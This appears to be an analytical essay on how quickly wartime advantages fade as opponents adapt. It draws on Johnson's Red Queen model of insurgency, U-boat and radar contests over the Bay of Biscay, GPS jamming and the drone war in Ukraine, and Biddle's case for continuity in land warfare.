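Johnson and colleagues explained the curve as a race between the insurgents, called the Red Queen, and the coalition, called the Blue King. R is the insurgents' lead. If the coalition countered every new insurgent method instantly and perfectly, R would stay at zero. In practice the coalition lags, so R moves in jerks, for reasons too complicated to track. The researchers therefore modeled these movements as coin tosses, in which heads adds one to R and tails subtracts one.

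We can't predict where a particular series of tosses will end up, but we know its typical distance from the start. Each toss adds the same amount to the variance, a measure of spread, so the variance after n tosses is proportional to n. The typical distance is the square root of the variance, so it grows as n^0.5. After 100 tosses, the lead is typically about 10 steps from zero in either direction.

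Johnson and colleagues then assumed that fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the size of the lead. If the lead grows as n^0.5, the gaps between fatal days shrink as n^(−0.5), which is the progress curve with b = 0.5. If the coalition never adapted, every toss would come up heads, the lead would grow as n, and b would be 1. If the coalition quickly canceled every gain, b would be close to zero. The values of b they measured were spread widely around 0.5.

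The coin tosses are also meant to explain why only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to analyze, including 9 of 18 in Iraq. In about half of such series, the insurgents' lead is mostly negative, so the coalition stays ahead and few soldiers die. But a province may also be quiet because few people there want to fight, as in Iraq's Kurdish north.

This makes it hard to judge commanders by their results. With a fair coin, neither side is more skillful, yet in about half the provinces the insurgents build up a lead and attack more and more often. Johnson and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same whether a lead comes from luck or from clever tactics. An insurgent commander in one of those provinces would have a record of steady improvement but only an even chance of gaining on the next toss.

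### What the formula misses

The pattern broke down in Iraq. Around the time of the American troop surge in 2007, the gaps between fatal days began to lengthen, and b turned negative when Johnson and colleagues restarted the count from that point. In their model, this happens when the coalition makes advances of its own instead of just responding. They also saw it as evidence that fatal attacks don't simply rise with the number of soldiers available as targets. Anyone who had extended the earlier curve into later years would have expected ever more frequent deaths. Restarting the count made forecasts accurate again, but this can only be done after the pattern has broken and doesn't help predict when it will break.

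The paper attracted more criticism when Science published a version of it in July 2011 under the title *Pattern in escalations in insurgent and terrorist activity*. That version added suicide bombings and 3,143 attacks by terrorist groups. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, argued that the study's view of the wars was too narrow. The study's data on improvised explosive devices (IEDs) covered 440 fatal attacks in Afghanistan, while coalition records showed at least 21,000 devices that had exploded or been found. For Iraq the figures were about 1,200 and 86,000. The post also objected that the model leaves out civilians, although counterinsurgency is largely a contest for their support, and that the paper dismissed rival explanations after little more than a look at two charts.

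The narrow data matter a great deal for describing the insurgency as a whole, but less for forecasting only the days on which soldiers die. Another blog post, *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, criticized the forecasts themselves, because the Science paper gave only one example and no systematic test on data not used to fit the model. The three provinces in the earlier version partly answer this criticism, but they are few, and the researchers chose them.

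Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who had studied similar data, suspected instead that an organization's size sets the pace of its attacks, according to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*. If so, a group that recruits more fighters would attack more often even if none of them learned anything, so the curve alone can't show that anyone adapted.

The later paper *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (Garcia-Bernardo, Dodds and Johnson, 2014) makes this worry more serious. It applied the formula to American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, which came faster and faster, then slowed down. People on the ground had no air defenses and could do little to stop a strike, so the paper attributed the whole pattern to the attacker's own resources and politics, including the closure of a main drone base in 2011. The same type of curve can therefore appear when the opponent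 has hardly any influence on it. However, the paper cites a report that militants did adapt, using vehicles less after 2011, when attacks on vehicles had peaked. That change would barely show up in a count of strikes, but it would matter a lot to a planner whose successes had all come from hitting vehicles.

The formula is probably best used to describe who is gaining in a contest. The evidence that opponents adapt because of a particular success comes from cases such as Trachenberg and Egypt, where people recorded what they were reacting to.

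### Do opponents change as much as Luttwak expects?

In *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?*, Antulio Echevarria (2010), a historian at the US Army War College and a former officer, thinks the theory exaggerates. He first disputes that war has a paradoxical logic of its own, since politics and mistakes often decide things that Luttwak attributes to the cycle of success and reaction. The German breakthrough of 1940 depended partly on the Allies' failure to attack supply columns stuck in traffic jams in the Ardennes. The Red Army halted near Warsaw in the summer of 1944 because Stalin wanted the Germans to crush the Polish uprising there. And the Allies' success brought them more success when Romania, a German ally, changed sides late in the war to join the winners.

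This dispute is partly about words. Echevarria agrees that other countries usually act to protect themselves against a very successful power, but he doesn't see a paradox in it. He calls their reactions "remarkably predictable" and says it would be surprising to find that success had ever consistently bred success. Both men would tell a commander to expect a reaction.

They differ more on how far opponents change in response to success. In 2010 many in Washington said that American strength in conventional war was driving enemies toward guerrilla fighting and terrorism. Robert Gates, then the defense secretary, said that enemies "have gone to school on us." Echevarria replied that this lumps very different enemies together and assumes that they can change more easily than the United States can. Most of these groups had been using irregular methods long before the American victory over Iraq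 in 1991. Al-Qaeda had used guerrilla and terrorist tactics more or less since its founding around 1988. The FARC, a Colombian rebel group, relied on the same mixture of guerrilla attacks and terrorism as it grew from about 2,000 fighters in 1982 to at least 15,000 in 2000 and then shrank to about 9,000.

Echevarria argued that such groups find change hard because they have built their organizations and the stories they tell about themselves around one way of fighting. Governments face a different obstacle, since a big change aimed at one rival also alters their position against all the others. In his view, opponents mostly refine what they already do. China, for example, had been adding advanced weapons since the 1980s while keeping the basic doctrine of People's War, which emphasizes manpower and long but limited conflicts.

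Echevarria's examples are stronger on insurgents than on states. A small group with no tanks or aircraft can't switch to conventional war, so its continued use of guerrilla methods is weak evidence of what it would do if it could choose. States do sometimes make large changes. Echevarria describes how the Israeli army shifted toward counterterrorism before 2006, found that fighting Hezbollah in Lebanon required conventional skills, and shifted back.

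Even so, the adaptations that made good records out of date in this section and the last were mostly refinements. The allies of 1813 fought with the same kinds of weapons but changed which battles they accepted. Egypt bought new missiles, but its army remained better at defending than attacking, and Sadat's plan allowed for that. Refinements can also spread quickly. Echevarria cites reports that Shia groups in Iraq got bomb designs and ambush techniques from Hezbollah and Iran, improved them in the field, and sent the results back for others to use, possibly including the Taliban. He concedes that American opponents "need not change radically" to find weaknesses and attack them.

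If he is right, the army with the AI planner should expect some of its knowledge of the enemy to stay accurate much longer than the rest. In month 21 the enemy will almost certainly still depend on trucks, and the trucks will probably still need roads. The planner's successes are much weaker evidence of which roads the trucks will take, at what hour, and how many will be decoys.

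## How quickly do wartime advantages wear off?

An army that expects its enemy to adapt also needs to know how soon. The cases so far give only a rough idea. The allies settled on a plan against Napoleon less than two months after he beat them at Bautzen, while Egypt took six years to answer the defeat of 1967, but both gaps depended a lot on when the fighting resumed. Measuring how fast an advantage fades during a war requires monthly records of results. Such records exist for the hunt for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay from 1942 to 1944 and for several contests in the war in Ukraine.

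Analysts call the time between one side's new measure and the other side's effective answer an adaptation cycle. It is hard to decide when an answer became effective, and there are at least three plausible dates in the radar contest over the Bay of Biscay.

### Radar over the Bay of Biscay

German submarines, or U-boats, sailed from ports in occupied France and had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic convoys. They were slow underwater, where they ran on batteries, and had to surface regularly to recharge them with their diesel engines. British aircraft patrolled the bay from September 1941 to catch U-boats on the surface, and by December their crews had learned to surface only at night.

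The aircraft carried radar with a wavelength of about a meter. By 1942 the radar could detect a U-boat up to 10 miles away, but it lost the target in the last mile, so crews couldn't aim their bombs in the dark. Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh, working outside official channels, developed a searchlight to cover that last mile. Bombers with the radar and the Leigh Light began night patrols in June 1942.

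Sightings alone are a poor measure of how well this worked, because they also rise when more aircraft fly or more U-boats cross. Wartime scientists therefore calculated a sweep rate:

sweep rate = (U-boats sighted × area of the bay) / (average number of U-boats present × hours flown)

The answer comes out in square miles per hour. It is the area an aircraft would have to search perfectly every hour to get the same number of sightings. McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, took the area as 130,000 square miles and got the number of U-boats from the war diary of their commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz. In June 1942 aircraft flew 2,600 hours and made 26 sightings, with an average of 5.23 U-boats in the bay. That gives 26 × 130,000 / (5.23 × 2,600), or about 249 square miles per hour. His figures for some other months give this:

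| Month | Sightings | Hours flown | U-boats present | Sweep rate (sq. miles/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | 26 | 2,600 | 5.23 | 249 |
| August 1942 | 37 | 3,200 | 5.35 | 281 |
| October 1942 | 18 | 4,100 | 9.39 | 61 |
| January 1943 | 10 | 3,130 | 6.77 | 61 |
| May 1943 | 98 | 5,350 | 11.35 | 210 |
| August 1943 | 7 | 7,000 | 5.52 | 24 |
| January 1944 | 22 | 5,000 | 11.32 | 51 |

The first collapse, in October 1942, followed the arrival of Metox, a French receiver that the Germans had adapted to listen for British radar. They had done this quickly after taking a radar set from a British bomber that crashed in Tunisia. A U-boat with a receiver can usually hear a searching aircraft first and dive. The radar pulse weakens with the square of the distance on its way to the U-boat, but the echo also has to travel back, so it weakens with the fourth power. Doubling the distance cuts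 the signal at the U-boat to a quarter and the echo at the aircraft to a sixteenth.

On these numbers, Metox, a cheap receiver, seems to have removed three-quarters of a new advantage within about four months. But Sternhell and Thorndike, in *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, a chapter of a history written just after the war, doubted that it had done this by detecting aircraft. Off Trinidad, where U-boats faced the same kind of radar, aircraft using it from August 1942 to January 1943 still searched about twice as effectively as aircraft without it. Sternhell and Thorndike suggested that the Leigh Light had scared U-boat crews into surfacing by day, which was much more dangerous, and that Metox gave them enough confidence to surface at night again.

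Bad weather and short days also cut sightings in autumn, but McCue found that hours of daylight explained only about 14 percent of the variation in the sweep rate. Codebreaking may matter more. The highest rate in his data, about 470, came in January 1942, before the Leigh Light was in use, and he suspects that the British were sending patrols to U-boat positions learned from decoded German messages.

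### A radar the Germans couldn't hear

In February 1943 the British began to use a new radar with a wavelength of 10 centimeters. Metox, the U-boats' radar warning receiver, could not detect wavelengths shorter than 130 centimeters. The sweep rate more than tripled between January and May, and in July aircraft sank 13 U-boats in the Bay of Biscay.

The Germans could see that something had changed but could not work out what. They suspected an infrared detector and tried special paints, which according to McCue made the U-boats easier to see on radar. They tested a receiver called Naxos-U that could in principle pick up the 10-centimeter signal, but it was too insensitive to detect anything, so they concluded that there was no such signal. They then decided that aircraft were homing in on radio waves from Metox itself, an idea that a British prisoner had encouraged, and in August Dönitz ordered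 his crews to stop using it.

The German air force had already captured a British bomber's 10-centimeter radar at Rotterdam in March 1943, and its scientists soon worked out how it functioned. But the U-boat command did not realize until September that aircraft were using the same wavelength against its boats. Sternhell and Thorndike had no explanation for the six-month delay. The first really effective receivers reached the U-boats in April 1944, about 14 months after the radar appeared.

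By then it hardly mattered, because the U-boats had found another way to avoid detection. In the summer of 1943 Dönitz ordered them to stay underwater as much as possible, and they kept to the Spanish coast, out of reach of aircraft from Britain. As a result, the sweep rate fell to 24 in August 1943, a month before the Germans understood the radar. The advantage of the 10-centimeter radar therefore lasted about 6 months if we count until sightings fell, 7 until the Germans understood it and 14 until they had a working receiver.

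The British flew the patrols to protect merchant ships, and a U-boat creeping through the bay underwater took far longer to reach them. McCue concluded that the search was effective largely because it forced U-boats into these slow passages. Judged by sightings, the patrols would have looked like a failure in August 1943, when they were using up a great deal of the time Dönitz's U-boats had at sea.

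The Germans were much quicker the next time. When a British bomber with a 3-centimeter radar came down in Berlin in January 1944, they assumed that aircraft would soon use such radar against U-boats and began developing a receiver at once.

### When fear does more harm than the countermeasure

Allied crews had worried about German receivers from the start. When a contact vanished from the radar screen as an aircraft approached, they took this as a sign that the U-boat had detected the radar. In late 1943 intelligence reports described an improved Naxos receiver that covered the 10-centimeter band, and sightings were already falling. Morale suffered, and several squadrons turned their radar off.

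Sternhell and Thorndike calculated the most harm the Naxos receiver could have done. Based on the results of earlier months, aircraft with 10-centimeter radar should have made 149 night contacts in the bay from October 1943 to January 1944. They sighted 46 U-boats (31 percent). In another 65 cases (44 percent), the radar picked up what was probably a U-boat, which then disappeared. The remaining 38 or so expected contacts (25 percent) never occurred. If Naxos was responsible for every missing sighting, it cut sightings by 69 percent.

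That is an upper limit, because it attributes the whole shortfall to the receiver. But part of it came from bombers without searchlights, which made one sighting instead of 25, probably because their crews lacked experience. Sternhell and Thorndike estimate that the loss averaged perhaps 25 to 50 percent over day and night and other areas.

Turning the radar off was a mistake even if it had lost 69 percent of its effectiveness. Under most conditions radar searched several times as much sea as the human eye. Suppose it found four U-boats for every one that a lookout found. After a 69 percent loss it would still find 1.24, and at night the lookout would find almost none. The squadrons compared the radar with its own record from the spring, but they should have compared it with searching by eye.

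Two years earlier the British had handled the same worry much better. In August 1941 some people noticed that aircraft without radar were finding more U-boats than aircraft with it, and suspected that the Germans were detecting the radar signals. Coastal Command, the part of the air force that hunted submarines, had its aircraft off Brest switch their radar off on alternate weeks. They made three contacts in 528 hours with the radar off and eight in 541 hours with it on. With so few contacts, a split at least that favorable to radar would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time. The test still showed that radar wasn't doing serious harm, and the Germans did not yet have a receiver.

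The Germans made a similar mistake. They fitted many U-boats with radar to warn of aircraft, but the captains hardly used it because they feared the Allies would detect it. This fear took hold long before the Allies had enough listening equipment to make detection a serious risk.

### How long the average innovation lasted

McCue also estimated the effect of a typical innovation with a method engineers use on vibrating systems. A mechanic can learn about a car's suspension by pushing down once on the fender and watching it bounce. McCue treated each new radar, receiver or tactic as a push, removed seasonal effects, and calculated how the sweep rate changed, on average, after a push.

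Innovations on both sides worked immediately and lost their effect between one and two months later. The sweep rate then swung somewhat against the side that had innovated, and kept swinging back and forth by smaller amounts. In a separate test, McCue found that the sweep rate in one month predicted the rate fairly well for the next four months but not after that. He concluded that something important changed about every five months, though he notes that the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

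I would not rely heavily on the one-to-two-month figure, because the British half of it is based on only two radars. The period looks longer in the raw numbers for the second radar, since the sweep rate kept rising for three months after February 1943.

The evidence seems stronger that staying submerged kept its effect much better than any German device did. Once the U-boats were underwater, the British had no quick way to force them up. The tactic also had serious drawbacks, and Dönitz had to order it twice because captains went back to travelling on the surface.

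Each British advantage was temporary, but McCue rejects the conclusion that the innovations canceled out. After June 1942 the seasonally adjusted sweep rate was almost always higher than before night patrols with radar began. The campaign as a whole was still worthwhile, because the patrols took about 78,000 hours of labor for each U-boat they sank, and the Germans needed at least 250,000 to build one.

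### Guided shells in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself using GPS signals. Ukrainian gunners found it very accurate when they first fired it in 2022. The Russians then placed jammers around headquarters and other fixed targets. GPS signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out with noise. Jamming is one form of electronic warfare, which also includes sending false signals and listening to the enemy's.

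Ukrainian researchers tracked nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023 at Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* takes their results from the New York Times, which had seen the confidential reports. Confirmed hits fell from 55 percent of shells in January 2023 to 7 percent in July and 6 percent in August. The cost per hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million.

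The hit rate fell by a factor of 55/6, or about 9.2, over seven months. If the fall was exponential, with the same fraction lost every month, the rate halved about 3.2 times (2^3.2 ≈ 9.2), or once every 2.2 months. The same curve gives 8 percent for July, close to the reported 7.

But the curve was drawn to pass through the January and August figures, so only the July figure tests it, and July is a month before the end. The figures are equally consistent with a hit rate that held up until April and then collapsed.

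The data have problems too. The Ukrainian assessments relied on people seeing where the shells landed, according to The Washington Post, which obtained them. The Ukrainians fired far fewer shells later in the period, and nobody saw where many of them landed. If half the August hits went unseen, the true hit rate was 12 percent and the halving time becomes 3.2 months. The cost per hit also rose only about sixfold, although a ninefold fall in the hit rate should have made each hit nine times as expensive if the price of a shell stayed the same. Rounding explains some of the difference, but the two figures may also count hits differently.

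None of this casts doubt on the collapse itself. The United States stopped sending the shells, and the gunners had already largely stopped using them because they took so long to program.

Other weapons did better against the same jammers. Ukraine received JDAMs, kits that turn ordinary aircraft bombs into guided ones, in February 2023. *Jamming JDAM*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense think tank in London, recounts that a Ukrainian air force spokesman praised their accuracy in March, and that a month later leaked American documents showed officials worrying about jamming. The Americans delivered a more resistant version in May. The Russians stepped up their jamming, and the hit rate reached a low in July but still averaged more than 60 percent over much of the year.

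Ukraine first received the GBU-39, a smaller bomb, in November 2023. It hit its target nearly 90 percent of the time, though the assessments covered at most its first six months. A ground-launched version did badly.

The 2.2-month halving time applies to one shell that depended on GPS, at a time when its users could not modify it. In January 2024 the Ukrainian command asked for M26 rockets, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and have no guidance to jam. The request fits Luttwak's expectation that unremarkable equipment stays useful for longer.

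### Patriot missiles against Iskanders

For most of the war, the American Patriot air defense system has been Ukraine's only reliable protection against the Iskander, a Russian ballistic missile that dives at its target at several times the speed of sound. In 2025, several reports suggested that the Russians had modified the Iskander to evade the Patriot.

RUSI's *Iskander*, a 2025 analysis by Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal, used a list of Russian strikes compiled by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk and confirmed by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Ukraine intercepted 20 of 128 Iskanders and similar North Korean missiles (about 15 percent) from January 2025 to the start of summer, 67 of 179 (37 percent) from June to September, and 14 of 78 (17 percent, according to the analysis) from October 1 to 24.

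The last two figures may not mean that the advantage halved in a month. Cranny-Evans and Kaushal warn against reading averages this way, because the results of individual attacks don't cluster around the average. Usually Ukraine stopped either nearly all the missiles in an attack or none of them. In 36 of the 50 summer attacks it stopped none, and 52 of the 67 interceptions came from six attacks. In one of those it shot down all eight missiles, and in another 17 of 27. Without those two attacks, the summer rate would have been 29 percent.

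Statistically, the summer record is closer to 50 results than to 179, and a few of them dominate. Ukraine also had only six Patriot batteries, so a failure to intercept may just mean that none was nearby.

Cranny-Evans and Kaushal think the rate had been falling since about 2024, with a brief recovery in mid-2025. They considered three explanations for the latest fall. The first is that the Russians may be firing the missile on a steeper path, so that it comes down faster. Doubling its speed would quadruple the force available for turning. The second is that the Russians may have improved the decoys that the missile releases. Cranny-Evans and Kaushal found both plausible but unproven. They were not convinced by the third, that the Russians were overwhelming the defenses with large salvos, because Ukraine seemed to do better against larger numbers.

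In 2026 the interception rate fell further, but for a different reason. Ukraine shot down 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to late November, about 8 percent of those fired, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). The 26 comes from Ukraine's air force, which doesn't publish how many missiles Russia fired, so the percentage relies on an estimate of 331 by Frontline Data Lab, a group of open-source researchers. *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) gives 7 percent for October alone.

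Ukraine was running out of interceptors. The American war with Iran had used up large numbers of them, and by August 2026 the US Patriot stock had fallen by at least 65 percent, according to an estimate in Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). The Pentagon then held back about 60 that Ukraine was expecting. Ukraine could still do well when it had missiles to fire. In one night in August it shot down seven Iskander-type missiles, as many as in the first three weeks of November, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Resumes Intercepting Russian Iskander-M/KN-23 Missiles* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky put the interception rate for one September attack on Kyiv at 60 percent, in Militarnyi's *Zelensky* (2026).

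I don't think anyone can work out a rate of decay from these figures, because the fall from 37 to 17 to 8 percent combines the effects of Russian improvements, chance and empty launchers. A commander who attributed the whole fall to Russian adaptation would look for better tactics when the crews mostly needed more missiles.

### The drone contest

The small drones that now cause most casualties in Ukraine began as ordinary radio-controlled aircraft. The operator steers the drone into its target while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera, so soldiers call it a first-person-view, or FPV, drone. It depends on two radio links, one for the operator's commands and one for the video. A jammer blocks the commands by broadcasting noise on the same frequency.

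The easiest response to jamming is to change frequency. In 2023 most drones used one of two frequencies, 868 or 915 megahertz. By 2025 they ranged from about 300 to 1,200, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on interviews with 38 soldiers, manufacturers and officials in Ukraine and Australia. Changing frequency is cheap for the drone's builder, but the defender has to buy many more jammers to cover the whole range. Molloy judged that neither the number of jammers nor their coverage along the front had kept up. Many drones now also hop rapidly between frequencies, and digital video has replaced the old analog signal, which anyone with a portable receiver could watch to see where the drone was heading.

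A more drastic response is to replace the radio links with a fiber-optic cable, a hair-thin strand of glass that the drone unrolls behind it. The Ukrainian electronic warfare expert Serhiy Beskrestnov first documented a Russian drone of this kind on March 7, 2024, and Ukrainians had copied it within a week.

Cycle length can be misleading. Copying the prototype took a week, but fiber-optic drones gave Russia a real advantage only about a year after Beskrestnov's sighting. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy about building a fiber-optic drone in 2022, when the problem was the price of the cable, $1,000 for 500 meters. Large-scale production of the cable came only in 2024 and 2025. By January 2026 the drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometers, and later reports describe 40 to 50.

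More than two years on, there is still no electronic defense against cable-guided drones. Soldiers shoot at them with shotguns, and the cables snag on trees, which forces the drones to fly slowly in woods. They have also made the older drones useful again. One soldier described sending a cable-guided drone to destroy the enemy's jamming station so that the older ones could follow.

The other way around jamming is onboard guidance, image-recognition software that takes over for the last part of the flight but still needs a clear view of the target. In October 2025 the Russians began to advance in vehicles under thick winter fog, which ordinary cameras couldn't see through, and in November they broke into the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine put heat-sensing cameras on many more of its drones. Axe wrote for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, that Russian gains peaked at about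 27 square miles a day on December 1 and 2 and fell to about four by the end of the year. He credits the cameras, though an offensive can also slow for other reasons, and the Russians had about 35,000 killed and wounded that December.

Some advantages end because a third party intervenes. From November 2025 the Russians fitted drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service, which resists jamming and let operators steer at long range. In January they used these drones to hit trucks on a highway far behind the front. On February 1, 2026, SpaceX, the American company that runs Starlink, blocked Russian users in Ukraine. This was about three months after the first such drones appeared and 17 days after a longer-range model first used Starlink. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reported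 that the block was already hurting Russian long-range strikes, but that the Russians were looking for substitutes.

A separate contest has developed over Russia's Shaheds, cheap long-range drones that fly into cities and power stations. Ukraine could not afford to shoot missiles costing millions of dollars at drones costing about $35,000, so it began building small interceptor drones for $1,000 to $5,000 each. Ukraine's overall interception rate fell during 2025, but it rose from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Molloy gives a rate of 92 percent for Shaheds in May.

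Russia first tried rear-facing cameras on its Shahed drones so that operators could spot approaching interceptors, then put air-to-air missiles on some Shaheds to threaten the helicopters that hunt them. In 2026 it added jammers at the back of the drone to break the interceptor's radio link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* reports mixed early results from the jammers. Ukrainian intelligence has described a new jet-powered model built to outrun interceptors.

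Russia's simplest response to better interception has been to send more drones. Raising the interception rate from 80 to 90 percent halves the number that get through, but doubling the number launched cancels that out. According to Kasapoğlu's *Ukraine's Drone War*, Russia launched more than 8,000 drones and decoys in May 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. So although the defenders intercepted a larger share, about as many drones may have reached their targets as the year before.

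### Who estimated the cycle, and how?

The usually quoted estimate of how long an advantage lasts in Ukraine is two weeks to three months. It comes from Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American think tank CNA, who looked at how quickly both sides were developing new drones and defenses in the summer of 2025. At about the same time, the war correspondent David Kirichenko estimated a few months, occasionally a few weeks. Axe reports both estimates in his CEPA article.

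Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, had earlier estimated that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before somebody has to reprogram or replace it, and that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Molloy's interviewees described weekly changes at the front and major modifications to long-range drones every four to six weeks.

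These are informed judgments by people who follow the war closely. None comes from a count of measures and countermeasures like McCue's, and I haven't seen anyone attempt one for Ukraine. The judgments are also about different things. A team may change its software every week to keep a single advantage for a year, so a one-week cycle doesn't mean that everything goes out of date in a week.

The evidence that adaptation is much faster now than in the past is weaker than I expected, since McCue's one to two months for the Bay of Biscay falls inside Bendett's range for Ukraine. Perhaps modern armies do invent answers faster and the averages are too rough to show it. Adaptation times vary much more within each war than between the two. The most important factors seem to be whether the enemy can work out what is hitting it and whether it already has something that would stop it. The Germans had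 a French receiver to adapt against the first radar, but they had no idea what the second one was. The Russians had plenty of GPS jammers before the first Excalibur arrived, but nobody had anything in stock that could jam a fibre-optic cable.

If Bendett is right, the hypothetical AI planner's twenty months of operations would span between 7 and 43 cycles, though turning that into a weight for each month takes a further calculation. The figures all concern devices and tactics, and a strategist's judgment may well go out of date more slowly.

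The table lists the durations, except for the Patriot, whose figures don't support one. In rows with start and end dates, the start date is the first use in the contest, which for some weapons came well before they arrived in large numbers.

| Advantage | What wore it down | How long it took | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter-wave radar with the Leigh Light, June 1942 | Metox, and perhaps the confidence it gave U-boat crews | About 4 months | Monthly sightings in McCue |
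| 10-centimeter radar, February 1943 | U-boats staying submerged | About 6 months | Monthly sightings in McCue |
| The same radar | Effective German receivers, April 1944 | About 14 months | Sternhell and Thorndike |
| Average Biscay innovation, 1942–44 | All reactions together | 1 to 2 months | Statistical estimate by McCue from very few innovations |
| Excalibur shells, 2023 | GPS jamming | Hit rate halved about every 2.2 months | Two months' hit rates from a Ukrainian study of nearly 3,000 shells, assuming exponential decline |
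| JDAM bombs, February 2023 | GPS jamming | Weeks until the first drop | Ukrainian assessments seen by The Washington Post |
| Russian vehicle attacks in fog, October 2025 | Heat-sensing cameras on drones | About 2 months | Russian territorial gains, cited by Axe for CEPA |
| Starlink on Russian drones, November 2025 | SpaceX blocking the service | About 3 months, or 17 days for the longer-range model | Dated events from the Institute for the Study of War |
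| Fiber-optic drones, March 2024 | No electronic answer by mid-2026 | More than 2 years so far | Interviews by Molloy |
| A radio at the front in Ukraine | Russian jamming | About 3 months | Patt's judgment, reported by Online.UA |
| A typical drone or drone defense in Ukraine | The next change by either side | 2 weeks to 3 months | Bendett's judgment, reported by CEPA |

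## Which skills carry over to a new opponent or a new kind of war?

Weapons and countermeasures can go out of date within months, but much of what a strategist knows doesn't depend on any particular weapon. An officer who has learned to keep a reserve, or to check that there is enough fuel for an advance, doesn't have to relearn this when the enemy changes radio frequencies.

An old record of a skill is useful only if armies still need that skill and the strategist can still use it against a new opponent. Supplying an advance, for example, mattered as much in 2022 as in 1940, but the Russian army that drove on Kyiv did it badly.

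### Biddle's case for continuity

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that land warfare has changed much less since the First World War than its weapons have. Since about 1914, weapons have been deadly enough to destroy any army that masses in the open. Four French field guns of that period could cover a football field with lethal fragments in one volley, and could fire 15 volleys a minute.

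By 1917 armies had found ways to survive this. Soldiers spread out, hid behind hills and in woods, and ran from one covered position to the next while others fired to keep the enemy down. Attackers also learned combined arms, which means using different kinds of troops to cover each other's weaknesses. Infantry find hidden enemies, tanks bring up heavy guns to destroy them, artillery keeps the defenders under cover, and engineers clear the mines. Defenders dug in several lines deep and kept reserves behind them.

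These habits greatly reduce the damage a weapon can do. By Biddle's figures, a single volley from an artillery battalion can wipe out a company of 100 soldiers standing in the open on a 200-yard front. If the company spreads out over an area 1,000 yards wide and 200 yards deep, it might lose fewer than ten, and about five if it is partly hidden and the shells land off center. Armies have kept spreading out as weapons have improved. In the nineteenth century they put roughly 2,500 to 25,000 troops in each square mile of battlefield. That density fell tenfold by 1918 and tenfold again by 1945.

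To see whether the war in Ukraine departed from the pattern, Biddle compared tank losses there with those of the world wars, as a share of the tanks each army had at the start. The shares can exceed 100 percent because armies also lost replacement tanks.

| Army and period | Tanks lost |
|---|---|
| Britain, four days at Amiens, 1918 | 98% |
| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
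| Russia, first 350 days in Ukraine | 50% to 96% |
| Ukraine, first 350 days | at least 51% |

Biddle made a similar calculation for artillery. If it caused 85 percent of Russian casualties in the first year, and if Ukraine's count of 146,820 casualties is right, then the roughly 1.65 million shells Ukraine fired caused about 8 casualties per hundred shells. The figure was about 3 in the Second World War and 2 in the First. Biddle sees a steady rise of about 0.05 a year, which would bring the First World War figure to 7.3 over the 106 years from 1916 to 2022, close to the estimate for Ukraine.

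The tank figures are weaker evidence than they look, because commanders hold back weapons that have become too vulnerable to use. If an anti-tank weapon scared every tank off the battlefield, as in Luttwak's imaginary example, the tank loss rate would be zero.

Biddle's evidence on territory is harder to dismiss. In September 2022 Ukraine retook 2,300 square miles around Kharkiv from a thin, badly prepared defense, while Russia needed ten months to take Bakhmut. Both sides had drones and precision weapons throughout. Results varied just as much in the world wars. In the spring of 1918 the Germans took nearly 4,000 square miles with hardly any tanks, and in 1943 at Kursk they lost more than 700 armored vehicles without breaking through. Across these cases, the attacker's skill and the depth of the defense predicted the result better than the equipment did. If that is still true, an army's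 record of combined-arms fighting should remain useful much longer than a record of success with a particular weapon.

He has long been skeptical of military revolutions. In 2004 he listed six inventions that people had hailed too early as revolutions, according to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the airplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. The atom bomb is an odd choice because it arguably did transform strategy, even if infantry kept fighting much as before.

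### The case for a break

Biddle published the essay in August 2023, and all the Ukrainian breakthroughs in it date from 2022. Since then, small drones have come to cause most of the casualties. Rob Lee, an American analyst who interviewed more than 15 Ukrainian commanders and intelligence officers near the front, told the podcast ChinaTalk that one brigade's commander put artillery's share of casualties at 90 percent in the summer of 2023 and drones' share at 80 percent later. Lee distrusts percentages like these when they have no clear source, and he doubts they would hold in other wars. But a change this large is probably real even if the numbers are rough.

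Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defense minister in 2019 and 2020, makes the fullest case that war has changed fundamentally. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), he accepts that new technology alone doesn't make a revolution. He notes that railways and the telegraph transformed supply and command in the nineteenth century, but armies kept fighting by much the same logic. His test is whether established methods stop producing the results commanders expect.

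He thinks several methods now fail that test. Western armies expect to move freely on the ground once their aircraft control the sky. In Ukraine, an army can keep enemy jets away and still have no protection from small drones flying a few hundred meters up. Drone operators can also see almost everything near the front, so troops who gather for an attack usually take losses before they reach the enemy. The Russians have largely given up big formations and send forward groups of a few soldiers.

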